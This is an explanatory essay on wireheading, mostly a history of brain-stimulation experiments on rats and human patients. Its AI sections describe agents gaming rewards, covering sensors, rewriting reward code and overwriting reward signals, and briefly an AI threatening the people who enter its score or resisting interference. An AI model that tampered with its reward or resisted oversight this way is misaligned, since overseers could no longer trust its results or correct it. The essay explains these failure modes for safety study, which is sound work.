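# Wireheading: from brain-stimulation experiments and science fiction to a failure of AI systems

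## What a wirehead is, and the terms needed to follow the word

"Wirehead" is a science-fiction word for a person addicted to the electric current that an implant feeds into the brain's pleasure centre. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the word to describe a machine that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Both uses go back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats operated a switch to stimulate their own brains.

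In the laboratory version, a rat stands in a box with a lever. Each press sends a short burst of current through an electrode in the rat's forebrain. The rat presses again even though it gets no food. James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University published the first such experiment in 1954, and the technique is now called intracranial self-stimulation.

The fictional version appears in Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy", set in Los Angeles in 2123. It opens with a building manager and a police officer finding Owen Jennison, an asteroid miner, dead in an armchair and grinning. A cord runs from a wall socket to a cylinder in the top of his head. The cylinder is a droud, which Niven calls "a current addict's transformer" (passage reprinted by AbeBooks). Jennison starved to death over some weeks, smiling the whole time, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025).

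The machine version is a software demonstration, *AIXIjs* (2017), in which an agent moves around a grid of squares and collects reward. One square lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every reward it reads from then on is about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number JavaScript handles reliably. This is far more than it could earn by the ordinary rules.

In all three cases, a signal that normally accompanies success arrives without it. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, suggests imagining a counter inside the agent's head that sets how satisfied it is. Wireheading is when something reaches in and turns the counter up. This picture is a good one, but it hides some differences in choice and enjoyment. The rat did not choose its electrode, while the central mystery of Niven's story is whether Jennison chose his droud, and nobody claims that the JavaScript program felt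 pleasure.

### Reinforcement and pleasure

Psychologists use "reinforcement" for whatever makes the behaviour before it more frequent. If a rat presses the lever more often with the current connected than with it disconnected, the current reinforces pressing. The term describes only this increase in frequency, which could occur because the rat enjoys the current or because it feels an urge to press that each burst renews without satisfying.

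Neuroscientists have names for the two possibilities. *Can they Feel?*, a paper on patients who are aware but cannot communicate, describes Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach's division of reward into "liking" (the pleasure itself), "wanting" (the motivation to get the thing, some of it unconscious) and "learning" (the associations and predictions formed from past rewards). Liking and wanting usually occur together, so ordinary speech can treat them as one, but they can also occur separately. *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process* gives the example of a footballer who is strongly driven to play but gets no pleasure from a training session, and concludes that persistent approach to a thing does not establish that an animal or person likes it.

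Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine in the brain, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of how much pleasure they feel. Dopamine surges from L-DOPA or amphetamine track how much people want more of the drug but correlate poorly with how much they like it. Because these results come from drugs, they cannot settle what any particular rat or patient felt during electrical stimulation, but they do make it unsafe to infer pleasure from behaviour.

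The essay *Are wireheads happy?* warns that someone could go to the trouble of finding a black-market brain surgeon and end up not happy at all, only desperate to keep the circuit running. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a reference entry on a site for AI safety research, accepts that most forms of wireheading proposed so far may work like this, but says there is no reason a form that does give pleasure could not exist. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the historical electrodes gave pleasure or only a desire for more stimulation.

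### Reward signal, reward function, utility function

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, takes the word "reinforcement" from psychology and uses it in the same sense. An agent, meaning any system that selects actions, takes an action. A program called the reward function then computes a number from a record of the result. Training adjusts the agent so that actions that preceded high numbers become more likely.

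Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use a version of this loop short enough to spell out. The language model writes a response and receives one number, r. The training program subtracts a baseline b, which is a running average of earlier rewards. It then changes the model's parameters by a small amount proportional to

(r − b) × ∇ log p

where p is the probability the model gave to that response, and the gradient ∇ log p is the direction of change that would make the response more probable. Say the baseline stands at 0.4. A response that earns 0.7 becomes a little more likely, and one that earns 0.1 a little less. Africa and Ting run 500 such rounds.

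A high r changes the parameters in the same way whether it came from a good answer or a corrupted scorer. The loop guarantees that past values of r shaped the agent, but not that the finished agent has r as its goal.

The example of a cleaning robot shows how the terms differ. It comes from a comment under *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short post by Leo Gao, with details added here. The robot's camera photographs the kitchen floor. Its reward function is a program that counts the pieces of rubbish in the picture and returns −1 for each. With three crisp packets on the floor, the reward signal, which is the number that reaches the learning program, is −3.

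A utility function, by contrast, ranks outcomes by assigning them numbers, and in theory an agent uses that ranking to choose its actions. A sensible one for this household would rank states of the kitchen rather than photographs of it. If a tea towel is hung over the lens, the reward signal rises from −3 to 0. The reward function has run exactly as its programmer wrote it, but nothing has improved according to the utility function.

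*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, makes a similar distinction using the example of a chess judge who awards 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the judge's verdict only through its own sensor. If it has modified the sensor to output 1 every time, it receives the same reward for losing as for winning.

The commenter who introduced the robot argues, more or less, that an agent with a utility function about floors would leave the camera alone, because covering the lens leaves the packets where they are. This argument is about an agent that predicts the outcomes of its plans and judges them by its current values. Another commenter replies that it depends on what those values are, since a value function that the agent has learned might well rate tampering highly. Both can be right, because the first assumes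 that the agent's values already concern the rubbish, and getting them to do so is a large part of the problem.

Utility is also different from happiness. *Are wireheads happy?* points out that an agent that chooses X over Y gives X the higher utility by definition, so utility in this sense reflects what the agent wants, whether or not the agent also likes it.

### The strict and the broad sense

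If the robot is capable enough to interfere with its own equipment, it has several ways to raise its score without cleaning, and authors name them differently. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate the "intended" reward, which would encourage the task, from the "observed" reward, which the agent receives, and ask where the agent can break the link between the two. Gao's post divides the cases slightly more finely. For the first row of the table, suppose the maker gives the robot one point for each piece it picks up.

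| What the robot does | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tips out its bin and collects the same packets again | specification gaming, or reward hacking | gaming, which is not tampering |
| Covers its camera | reward function input tampering | reward-function-input tampering |
| Rewrites the program that computes the reward | reward function tampering | reward function tampering |
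| Overwrites the number on its way to the learning program | wireheading | reward function tampering |

Gao would reserve "wireheading" for the last row. Everitt and colleagues note that people sometimes use the word for tampering with the program or its output, which covers the last two rows. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, uses it for an agent that resets the simulated needs its reward function uses to compute the reward, and classes this as input tampering, which puts it in the same row as the covered camera.

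In the strict sense that covers all three, wireheading is an agent's interference with the mechanism that produces or carries its own reward signal, technically called reward tampering. The broad sense also covers the robot with the bin, because it includes any way of collecting reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. Reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, is close to the broad sense, and many authors count strict wireheading as one kind of reward hacking.

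Africa and Ting use both senses in a single paper. They first describe wireheading as any way of raising the reward signal without a matching improvement at the task, which includes the bin trick. They later restrict it to manipulation of the measurement process, which excludes the trick, because gaming and tampering need different remedies. To prevent gaming, designers need a reward function that better captures what they want. Improving the reward function cannot prevent tampering, which requires an architecture in which the agent cannot get control of the signal.

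The line between the measurement and the world is less clear than the table makes it look. If a robot sweeps the packets under the sofa, it hasn't touched the camera or the code, but the picture no longer measures the rubbish in the room. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* classifies such cases by how narrow the manipulated channel is. On his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer does.

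Armstrong's example is an AI whose makers reward it for raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its internal counter, threatens the people who enter the score, or builds a small dome round each barometer and pumps in air. If it floods the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it fails its makers badly, but on the same scale as the task they set, and Armstrong does not count that as a central case of wireheading. If the domes grew until they merged, there would be no point at which wireheading turned into the other kind of failure. Armstrong accepts this, and also that whether the AI is wireheading depends on somebody's purpose. If the makers cared only about the barometer readings, the AI would be doing its job. One commenter asks why wireheading should be separated from other reward hacking, since the cure is a better reward function either way. Africa and Ting's point about architecture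 seems a sufficient answer.

Meanwhile the older, human meaning has stayed in use, and it has a broad version of its own. The Alignment Forum entry begins with electrical stimulation of the brain and then extends the term to "counterfeit utility", with cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling as examples. Tomasik, in an essay on wireheading in organisms and AIs, uses it for the faking of reward signals generally. AI writers also discuss a machine that wireheads people. Someone gives a powerful system the goal of making humans happy, and it drugs or wires them. In that story the system may never have touched its own reward. (There is an unrelated meaning as well, an expert in computer hardware or local networks. The hackers' glossary known as the Jargon File lists it under *wirehead* and thinks it probably comes from the science-fiction slang.)

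### Seven features of the image

The idea of the wirehead has appeared in animal laboratories, hospitals, novels, essays, mathematical models and AI training runs. A writer can use one part of the idea without another, so it helps to describe the parts separately.

1. The shortcut to reward. The signal comes without whatever normally earns it. For each source one can ask what the signal was and what it bypassed.

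2. Felt pleasure. The Alignment Forum entry imagines a civilisation of wireheads "blissing out" while robots feed them. Lever counts alone cannot establish anything of the kind.

3. Compulsion without satiation. A hungry animal eats and then stops. The wirehead of popular imagination never has enough.

4. Neglect of other needs. Jennison starves. Retellings of the rat experiments differ here: Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, whereas AISafety.info has some of them pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. These are different claims, and the second needs better evidence than repetition.

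5. Withdrawal into stupor. The current addicts of Niven's story are barely functional, like zombies, in SFF Remembrance's description. AISafety.info allows that an AI with its reward at maximum might likewise simply stop doing anything, but adds that a powerful one might act to keep anybody from interfering.

6. Who fits and controls the wire. It may be an experimenter, a doctor, the addict, an enemy, or the machine itself. In Niven's future people blame current addicts for their condition, because nobody gets the implant without knowing that addiction will follow. That judgement collapses if someone else did the fitting, which is what Jennison's friend suspects.

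7. Who is harmed. Jennison's droud kills Jennison. Dario Amodei and colleagues, in a 2016 passage that *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) quotes, were more concerned about bystanders. They describe agents that assign themselves high reward "by fiat", and they single out the case in which a human being is part of the mechanism that delivers the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or hurt that person.

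## The rat experiments, 1954 to 1978

In 1953 James Olds arrived at Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill with a doctorate in psychology and almost no experience working with brains. Peter Milner, a graduate student there, taught him to implant electrodes. They wanted to see how a rat would behave when current reached the midbrain reticular system, an area that controls sleep. But an X-ray showed that Olds had placed the electrode in his first rat well forward of this target, in the forebrain. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, attributes the discovery to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight". The rat died before the tests were over and nobody recovered its brain, so the exact site of the electrode remains unknown.

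Olds had the insight on a Sunday morning, according to *James Olds*, Thompson's (1999) memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. He had gone in to check that everything was ready for Monday. He put the rat in an open enclosure and gave it quarter-second bursts of current with a hand-held button. The rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst. Olds went home and announced that he had made a real discovery that would still be there the next day.

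Olds told the story more than once, and the versions differ. In a 1956 article that Thompson reprints at length, he stimulated the rat whenever it went to corner A of a large box. It returned several times, then wandered off and fell asleep. The next day it seemed even more interested in corner A, which the experimenters took for curiosity. They began to think of the current as a reward only after they gave the rat a burst for every step towards corner B and it got there within five minutes. In Olds's later essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, the rat comes back after the first burst, comes back sooner after the second, and stays after the third "with an excited and happy look", and Olds is already convinced by then. The earlier version is probably the better guide, because in it the idea of reward follows from tests that could have contradicted it.

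In one of those tests, the experimenters gave the same rat no food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of each arm. When it was halfway down the right arm, they sent current into its brain. The rat learned to go there, stopped at that point every time, and never went on to the mash.

To convince other psychologists who studied learning, Olds and Milner needed a measurement that did not depend on an experimenter delivering the stimulation by hand. The standard instrument was the Skinner box, a small chamber in which an animal earns a reward by pressing a lever. The laboratory didn't own one, so Milner built one. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn to press the lever, and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single burst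 of stimulation from the experimenter was enough to start it pressing again, and the cycle worked each time it was repeated.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the lever results from a larger group of rats. Of the places tested, the septal area in the forebrain appeared most rewarding. Olds's later review, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), gives figures showing that the same box could detect attraction, indifference and avoidance. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay where it had to stand to look out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding current, it pressed 200 times or more even in the first hour. When the current was unpleasant, it pressed two or three times in the whole experiment.

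Other researchers had already stimulated the same tissue and missed the effect. Walter Hess, who won a Nobel Prize in 1949, had stimulated these regions in waking cats. Erna and Frederic Gibbs reported in 1936 that stimulation could make a cat purr. They tried more than 400 sites and got purring at three, all in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later recorded the fastest self-stimulation in rats. (The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature.) Norgren's explanation is that Hess and Frederic Gibbs had trained as physicians and were studying other things, while Olds recognised learning because he had written his dissertation on learning in children.

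### Reward that is not relief

The result mattered to psychologists because the leading theory of the time, drive reduction, could not explain it. According to this theory, hunger or injury sends a flood of signals, called the drive, into the nervous system. The drive makes the animal active, and whatever the animal was doing when the drive subsided becomes more likely the next time. Food rewards a hungry rat only because it reduces the hunger. Olds's essay condenses the theory into a law: "Learning occurs only when discomfort is relieved."

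If that is right, adding excitation to a brain should punish the animal or do nothing. Neal Miller, the theory's chief proponent, was working with José Delgado at Yale and had found places in the brain where stimulation did punish. Olds recalled that in 1953 he misread the title of one of Miller's talks and briefly thought Miller was going to reward animals by switching the current on. Miller was doing the opposite, but the idea stayed with Olds.

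Olds's rats repeatedly switched on the current themselves, and they did so with electrodes at many different sites in the brain. In an early survey, he placed 76 electrodes in a roughly random sample of points in the midbrain and forebrain. The rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of these points and avoided the current at 11. At the other 29, it had no effect on motivation.

Colleagues objected that the current merely excited the animal, and that an excited large rat in a small box would hit a big pedal by accident. A subtler objection was that each burst of current left something like an itch, which the next burst relieved. The rat would then be escaping discomfort, and drive reduction could still explain its behavior.

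Olds answered both objections with a maze. He trained hungry rats to run from a start box to a pedal that gave them current, and compared them with equally hungry rats running for food. The current group made fewer errors from trial to trial, which mere agitation would not produce. The first run of each day was the decisive test, because the rats had received no current since the day before and could have had no fresh itch. That run took more than 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, then 30, then 12. By the end, the rats ran as fast for current as the others did for food, and in a straight runway they ran much faster.

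The next test measured how much pain a rat would accept for the current. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the lever opposite. The experimenter raised the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. In 1958 Olds judged the drive for current to be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger "in some cases". The later essay reports that the rats took four times as much footshock, and omits that qualification. Both figures compare the current only with one day's hunger, so they don't show that rats want it more than anything else.

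All this weakened the theory but did not fully refute it. In 1958 Olds claimed only that one of its implications was incorrect. He allowed that the current might be reducing some unidentified drive, and the later essay also leaves open that reward might work by inhibiting other neurons.

Experiments on hunger made those defences of the theory harder to sustain. Current in one part of the lateral hypothalamus makes a rat eat, and current in a nearby "satiety centre" makes it stop. If hunger is discomfort and fullness is relief from it, a rat should avoid stimulation of the first area and seek stimulation of the second. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate. Olds writes that rats withdrew from stimulation of the satiety centre. Using much finer electrodes,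 Olds and two colleagues found in 1971 that some points elicited only eating, some only drinking, and others only self-stimulation. The 1962 paper had therefore gone too far in concluding that eating could not be produced without reward, and the overlap it found may have come partly from electrodes that reached several neighbouring systems at once. The overlap is still hard to explain if hunger is nothing but discomfort.

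### Where the electrode lies

The rats' behaviour depended heavily on the electrode's position, and a difference of a millimetre or two could change it. Popular accounts tend to obscure this by referring to "the" pleasure centre and "the" rat. Olds reported these rates for different sites in 1958.

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
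| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000, frequently |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |

A press at any of these sites delivered the same stimulation, a burst of at most half a second. Olds explained the differences in pressing rate by the number of cells the current reached. He raised the current in steps of 10 microamperes, reasoning that each step brought a wider ring of cells to the point of firing. At some sites the rat pressed faster with every step, as though each ring held more "reward" cells. In the middle hypothalamus the rate rose and dipped, because the wider rings included some cells with a punishing effect. In part of the septal area the rate jumped to about 500 an hour at the lowest effective current and then stayed flat, even at 15 times that current. One rat showed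 this flat response every day for eight months.

*Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013) describes the vigour of reward seeking as depending jointly on how strong the reward is and how much the animal has to do to get it. The rate at which a rat presses a single lever therefore cannot, by itself, show how rewarding the current is.

Whether the rats ever had enough also depended on where the electrode was. When Olds let them press for an hour a day, they usually kept the same pace for as many days or months as he tested them. One rat with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus pressed about 5,000 times in each of 15 daily sessions. Differences between sites appeared when he left the current available around the clock. A rat with an electrode in the anterior medial hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept,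 then woke and resumed at the same rate. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes generally went on, in Olds's words, "as long as physiological endurance permitted".

Rats with electrodes in the forebrain, including the septal area named in the 1954 paper's title, slowed down early. One rat with a septal electrode pressed the lever 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but no more than that when given 24 hours. Olds called this genuine satiation, and he found nothing like it with hypothalamic electrodes. The insatiable rat of popular memory is therefore a rat with a hypothalamic electrode.

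Retellings have also combined figures from different sessions. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, cites Olds's 1956 article and describes some of his rats as pressing for 24 hours without rest, "as often as 5,000 times per hour". In the fuller 1958 account, rats reached rates near 5,000 in hour-long sessions, and the rat that went a day without rest pressed at less than half that rate.

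A rat that keeps pressing a lever does not necessarily want the strongest possible current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a choice of levers. Both levers delivered the same burst, but one also raised the current slightly for the next burst and the other lowered it. Over sessions of six hours and four hours, each rat switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range. Higher currents may have begun to reach punishing cells, as they did in Olds's middle hypothalamus.

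Bodily needs also affected how much a rat pressed. At some sites a hungry rat pressed more than a full one, though only within a limited range of currents. Sex hormones had a similar effect at other sites. Olds castrated one rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain, and tested it over several cycles of hormone injections. The rat pressed for a current of 15 microamperes when its hormone level was high, but would not press even for 55 when the level was low. Across 16 animals, sites where hunger raised the rate tended to be sites where the hormone lowered it. Olds inferred that the brain has separate reward systems for food and sex, and that an electrode stimulates whichever is closest. At such sites the current seems to have acted more like a strong dose of one particular reward than a substitute for all of them.

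Later mapping identified the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres running through the hypothalamus, as the most reliable place for self-stimulation. Researchers are still investigating which of its fibres matter. *Dopamine and Beyond* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) explains why the popular answer, dopamine, is too simple. Researchers timed pairs of pulses to estimate how fast the relevant fibres conduct and how quickly they recover, and the results suggested insulated, fairly fast fibres running from front to back. Dopamine fibres in the rat are thin, uninsulated and slow, and they run from back to front.

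Pallikaras and Shizgal also reject a proposal that would preserve dopamine's central role, in which the fast fibres excite the dopamine cells, which then pass on the whole signal. If this were true, drugs acting on dopamine should change how strong a current the rat needs for a given amount of reward, but in 27 of 32 rats they did not. A dopamine drug did produce the corresponding change when researchers used light to activate the dopamine cells directly. Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore favour a model with at least two pathways, one using dopamine and one not, whose outputs meet further along.

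### Whether the rats starved

The evidence for starvation comes from experiments in which food and current were available only during the same short part of the day. The rat that pressed for 26 hours and then slept was in a different kind of experiment. It did not starve, and the published graph shows its presses but not its meals.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats access to food for one hour a day, along with a second bar that delivered brain stimulation during that hour. Ten rats had electrodes in the hypothalamus and four in the septal area. Six of the hypothalamic rats spent most of the hour pressing the bar for stimulation, largely ignored the food, and starved themselves. The other four hypothalamic rats and all four septal rats kept their weight. Olds's essay describes a similar experiment with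 45 minutes of feeding a day, just long enough for a healthy meal. Those rats gave up food almost entirely and "would have died of starvation but for the benign intervention of the experimenter".

The feeding schedule explains much of this result. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats could get food for only one hour a day, so a rat that spent that hour on brain stimulation had nothing to eat until the next day. Skipping lunch for a chess game is harmless, but doing so every day could kill a person whose only meal was lunch. The experiment does show a remarkably strong preference, since it persisted as the rats grew hungrier. It doesn't show what the six rats would have done if food had always been available.

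Rats on short feeding hours can also starve without an electrode. Boakes, in *Self-Starvation in the Rat* (2014), reviews experiments in which rats have a running wheel and a limited period each day to eat. Some lose weight until they die, unless the experimenter removes them. They eat less than resting rats on the same schedule, although one would expect them to eat more as they get thinner. Epling (1984) summarises one such study, in which rats had 30 minutes a day to eat. The control rats' weight levelled off, but every rat with a wheel kept losing weight and died. The parallel with the electrode experiments is imperfect, because in most of the wheel studies the rats could not reach the wheel at mealtimes, so running could not have competed directly with eating. Still, nobody concludes from these deaths that running is the greatest pleasure a rat can feel, and starvation beside an electrode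 is no better evidence that stimulation is.

*The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) sets out competing explanations for why the electrode rats neglected their food. G. Spies found in 1965 that rats with electrodes in the "feeding centre" of the lateral hypothalamus chose current over food even after long deprivation, while rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. He suggested that the current triggered the brain mechanism that normally registers a meal, even in a starving rat. Routtenberg and Lindy pointed to side effects, since current in this region can reduce eating by altering body temperature and blood glucose or by making the animal restless. Stutz, Rossi and a colleague proposed in 1971 that the rats were still hungry but preferred the current because it was potent and immediate.

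These explanations predict different behavior in a rat that receives the current without working for it. If the current suppresses hunger, or makes the rat too hot or restless to eat, free current should reduce eating as earned current does. If the rat is choosing between two rewards, free current should leave the food lever as attractive as before. In a 1971 test, free current did not reduce eating. Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with water as well as food.

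The experimenters adjusted the current for each of 16 rats to get the fastest pressing without convulsions or disturbed movement. The rats first went without water for 23½ hours a day and learned to earn it in a daily half-hour session, in which each lever press delivered a tenth of a millilitre. Then, for four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered brain stimulation, and a magnetic tape recorded the exact timing of every burst. After a recovery period with water alone, the experimenters used each rat's own tapes to stimulate its brain in the same pattern as before, regardless of what the rat did. Two weeks later they repeated the whole procedure with food pellets.

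Eight of the 16 rats almost completely neglected water when they could press for current, and the same eight neglected food. The other eight kept pressing for both. Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as neglectful if its pressing for food or water stayed below half its earlier rate on all four days and did not increase. When the current came from the tape, neither group ate or drank significantly less. The neglectful rats pressed for food somewhat more than they had during recovery, though not more than at the start. Rossi and Stutz suspected that these rats were still regaining lost weight.

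This is good evidence against the idea that the current switched hunger off. In a further test, half-minute trains of current made no rat eat, drink or gnaw, so there was no sign that the electrodes were driving the hunger or thirst systems directly. That leaves competition between rewards, some of which may have been for time and place. A rat pressing for current had to stand at one wall while its water was at the other, whereas a rat receiving current from the tape could stand where it liked. The comparison therefore can't separate the pull of the current from the time it takes to earn it. It also fits oddly with the image of the wirehead, because a droud delivers current without any pressing, and the rats that received current that way, in short bursts for half an hour a day, went on eating and drinking.

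Rossi and Stutz implanted electrodes in 22 rats and dropped six that pressed fewer than 50 times in ten minutes. Eight of the remaining 16 neglected food and water, a little over a third of all the rats implanted. Seven of the eight had their electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, where the bundle's fibres converge. None of the unaffected rats had an electrode in the bundle itself. The neglectful rats had also pressed faster for current before any food or water was at stake. Rossi and Stutz took this to mean that the strength of the reward was what mattered, but they admitted that site and strength were correlated in their rats. Separating the two would require a site outside the bundle that rats stimulated just as eagerly, and nobody had found one. The strength of the current does seem to affect the choice, since in another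 experiment thirsty rats pressed mostly for current when it was strong and mostly for water when it was weak.

Fewer experiments were done without rationing. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave one rat unbroken access to the current for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or roughly 840,000 in total. The experimenters ended the session, and nothing in the daily record suggested that the rat would have stopped by itself. This is a more impressive example of compulsion than Olds's 26 hours.

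The rat that averaged 29.2 presses a minute for 20 days is evidence against the idea that rats starve themselves for stimulation. No rat survives 20 days without water, so it must have stopped to drink, and it could hardly have kept up that pace without eating. Olds describes rats at good sites pressing once or twice a second. At one press a second, 29.2 presses a minute would take up about half the day, leaving the other half for eating, drinking and sleep. The count of presses cannot show whether the rat kept its full weight. This one animal with one electrode shows that a rat can survive weeks of unlimited access to the current, but not that a rat with unlimited food and current will always look after itself.

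Some rats with an electrode even overate. In *An animal model of excessive eating*, Wilson and Cantor (1987) gave 19 rats unlimited wet mash and water, but brain stimulation only occasionally, after a set interval or a set number of presses. Fourteen of them ate at least 150 per cent more mash than in comparison sessions, and eleven of those fourteen ate nearly half a day's food in three hours. The rats ate in the time between bursts of stimulation. In separate tests, the electrodes did not trigger eating directly.

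The starvation reports are sound for the conditions tested. When the electrode was at certain sites, the current was strong, and food was available only during the same short session, many rats chose the current over food, and some would have starved to death. AI writers have often repeated the general claim that a rat with a wire in its brain forgets to eat, without mentioning these three conditions.

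### What pressing says about pleasure

Psychologists in 1954 readily inferred pleasure from behaviour. Norgren recalls that they treated reinforcement as another word for reward and took reward to mean pleasure. By 1956 Olds was writing about "pleasure centers" in *Scientific American*. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) are more careful in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, where they define a reward as something for which an animal will work. The experiments with levers, mazes and grids all measured reward in that sense, and none of them separately measured enjoyment.

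The stimulated rats were active, unlike Niven's stupefied addicts. After the first burst of current at a rewarding site, a rat sniffed in every corner of the box and handled whatever it came across until it hit the pedal again. Olds describes animals so drunk that they lay limp and did not react even to unpleasant stimulation. A few bursts through a rewarding electrode brought them to their feet, and they then stimulated themselves for as long as the current stayed on. When the experimenter switched it off, they sank back into their stupor.

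Such eagerness could still be wanting without liking. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe a "priming effect", in which a recent burst of stimulation energises the rat to seek the next. The first Skinner-box rat seems to have shown something similar, since it gave up after about seven unrewarded presses and began again as soon as it received one free burst. That looks more like a renewed urge than a memory of pleasure. The maze rats complicate this reading, because they ran fast on the first trial of the day without a burst beforehand. They must have carried over some expectation from the day before. But a rat could expect stimulation and work for it whether or not it liked it.

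Warren Roberts's experiments, which Olds reports in his essay, are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that self-stimulation shows pleasure. At some sites in the brain, a rat would work to turn the current on and then work quickly to turn it off. At others, a rat pressed the pedal very fast, as if it could not get enough, when it could not leave the box, but fled if it could find any way out.

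## Electrodes in human patients, and whether the current gave pleasure

Unlike Olds's rats, human patients could describe how the current felt. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist and neurologist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into psychiatric patients in 1950, three years before Olds reached McGill, and later gave some of them a button to stimulate themselves. Other doctors have since implanted electrodes to treat pain, Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. Some of these patients reported great pleasure, while others pressed a button repeatedly but described something closer to frustration.

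### Heath's patients at Tulane

Heath thought that the central problem in schizophrenia might be anhedonia, the absence of pleasure. A person who never feels pleasure has no rewards to guide their behavior. In *The Pleasure Shock*, her biography of Heath, Lone Frank compares such a patient to a horse that is whipped whatever it does and never gets a carrot. Heath proposed to give these patients pleasure by stimulating the septal region, the forebrain area that Olds and Milner would soon mention in the title of their rat study.

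He found his patients at Charity Hospital in New Orleans and on what the journalists Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, called the "dimly lit back wards of the state mental hospitals". His team drilled through each patient's skull, guided the electrodes into place, and left them there, for days at first and later for years.

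In June 1952 Heath told a symposium that 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia had improved markedly or significantly. His colleagues objected that he had no adequate control group, that his explanation was unconvincing, and that the electrodes might not be where he thought they were. Two patients died of brain abscesses after the operation, and others had seizures and infections, according to The New York Review of Books, which draws on Baumeister's (2000) history of the programme, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*. The patient Heath considered his best result, a 17-year-old girl, began having seizures on the operating table and spent two days in a coma.

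Heath's patients were severely ill and lived in the institution that was proposing the operation, and some had intellectual disabilities, so it is unclear what their consent meant. At first Heath intended to treat them. Later his team put electrodes into patients with schizophrenia and then gave them LSD and mescaline to provoke psychosis and record it, without expecting the drugs to help. The patients' dependence on their doctors matters for the evidence as well as the ethics, because a patient who relies on a doctor for everything has a reason to report what the doctor hopes to hear.

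### The self-stimulation reports of 1963

Heath published two reports on human self-stimulation in 1963. Bishop, Elder and Heath's *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* appeared in *Science*. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients and what they said about the buttons they pressed.

The first was a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning. José Delgado, the Yale physiologist who had worked with Neal Miller on punishing stimulation, summarises his case in a popular book, *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). For 17 weeks the man carried a small stimulator with several buttons, each wired to a different point in his brain, and a counter that recorded his presses. He most often pressed a button wired to the septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never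 reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The same button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He therefore had at least three reasons to press it, which the counter could not distinguish: it felt good, it seemed to bring him close to something better, and it kept him awake.

Patient B-10, who had epilepsy, said he liked the septal stimulation, but the button he pressed most sent current to the centromedian nucleus of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This stimulation made him irritable. He felt that he was about to recall a memory but could not quite grasp it, so he pressed again to bring it into focus. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate themselves often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Delgado's summary of what appears to be the same case gives the septal button the highest count, and so omits the mismatch between how often the patient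 pressed a button and how much he said he liked it.

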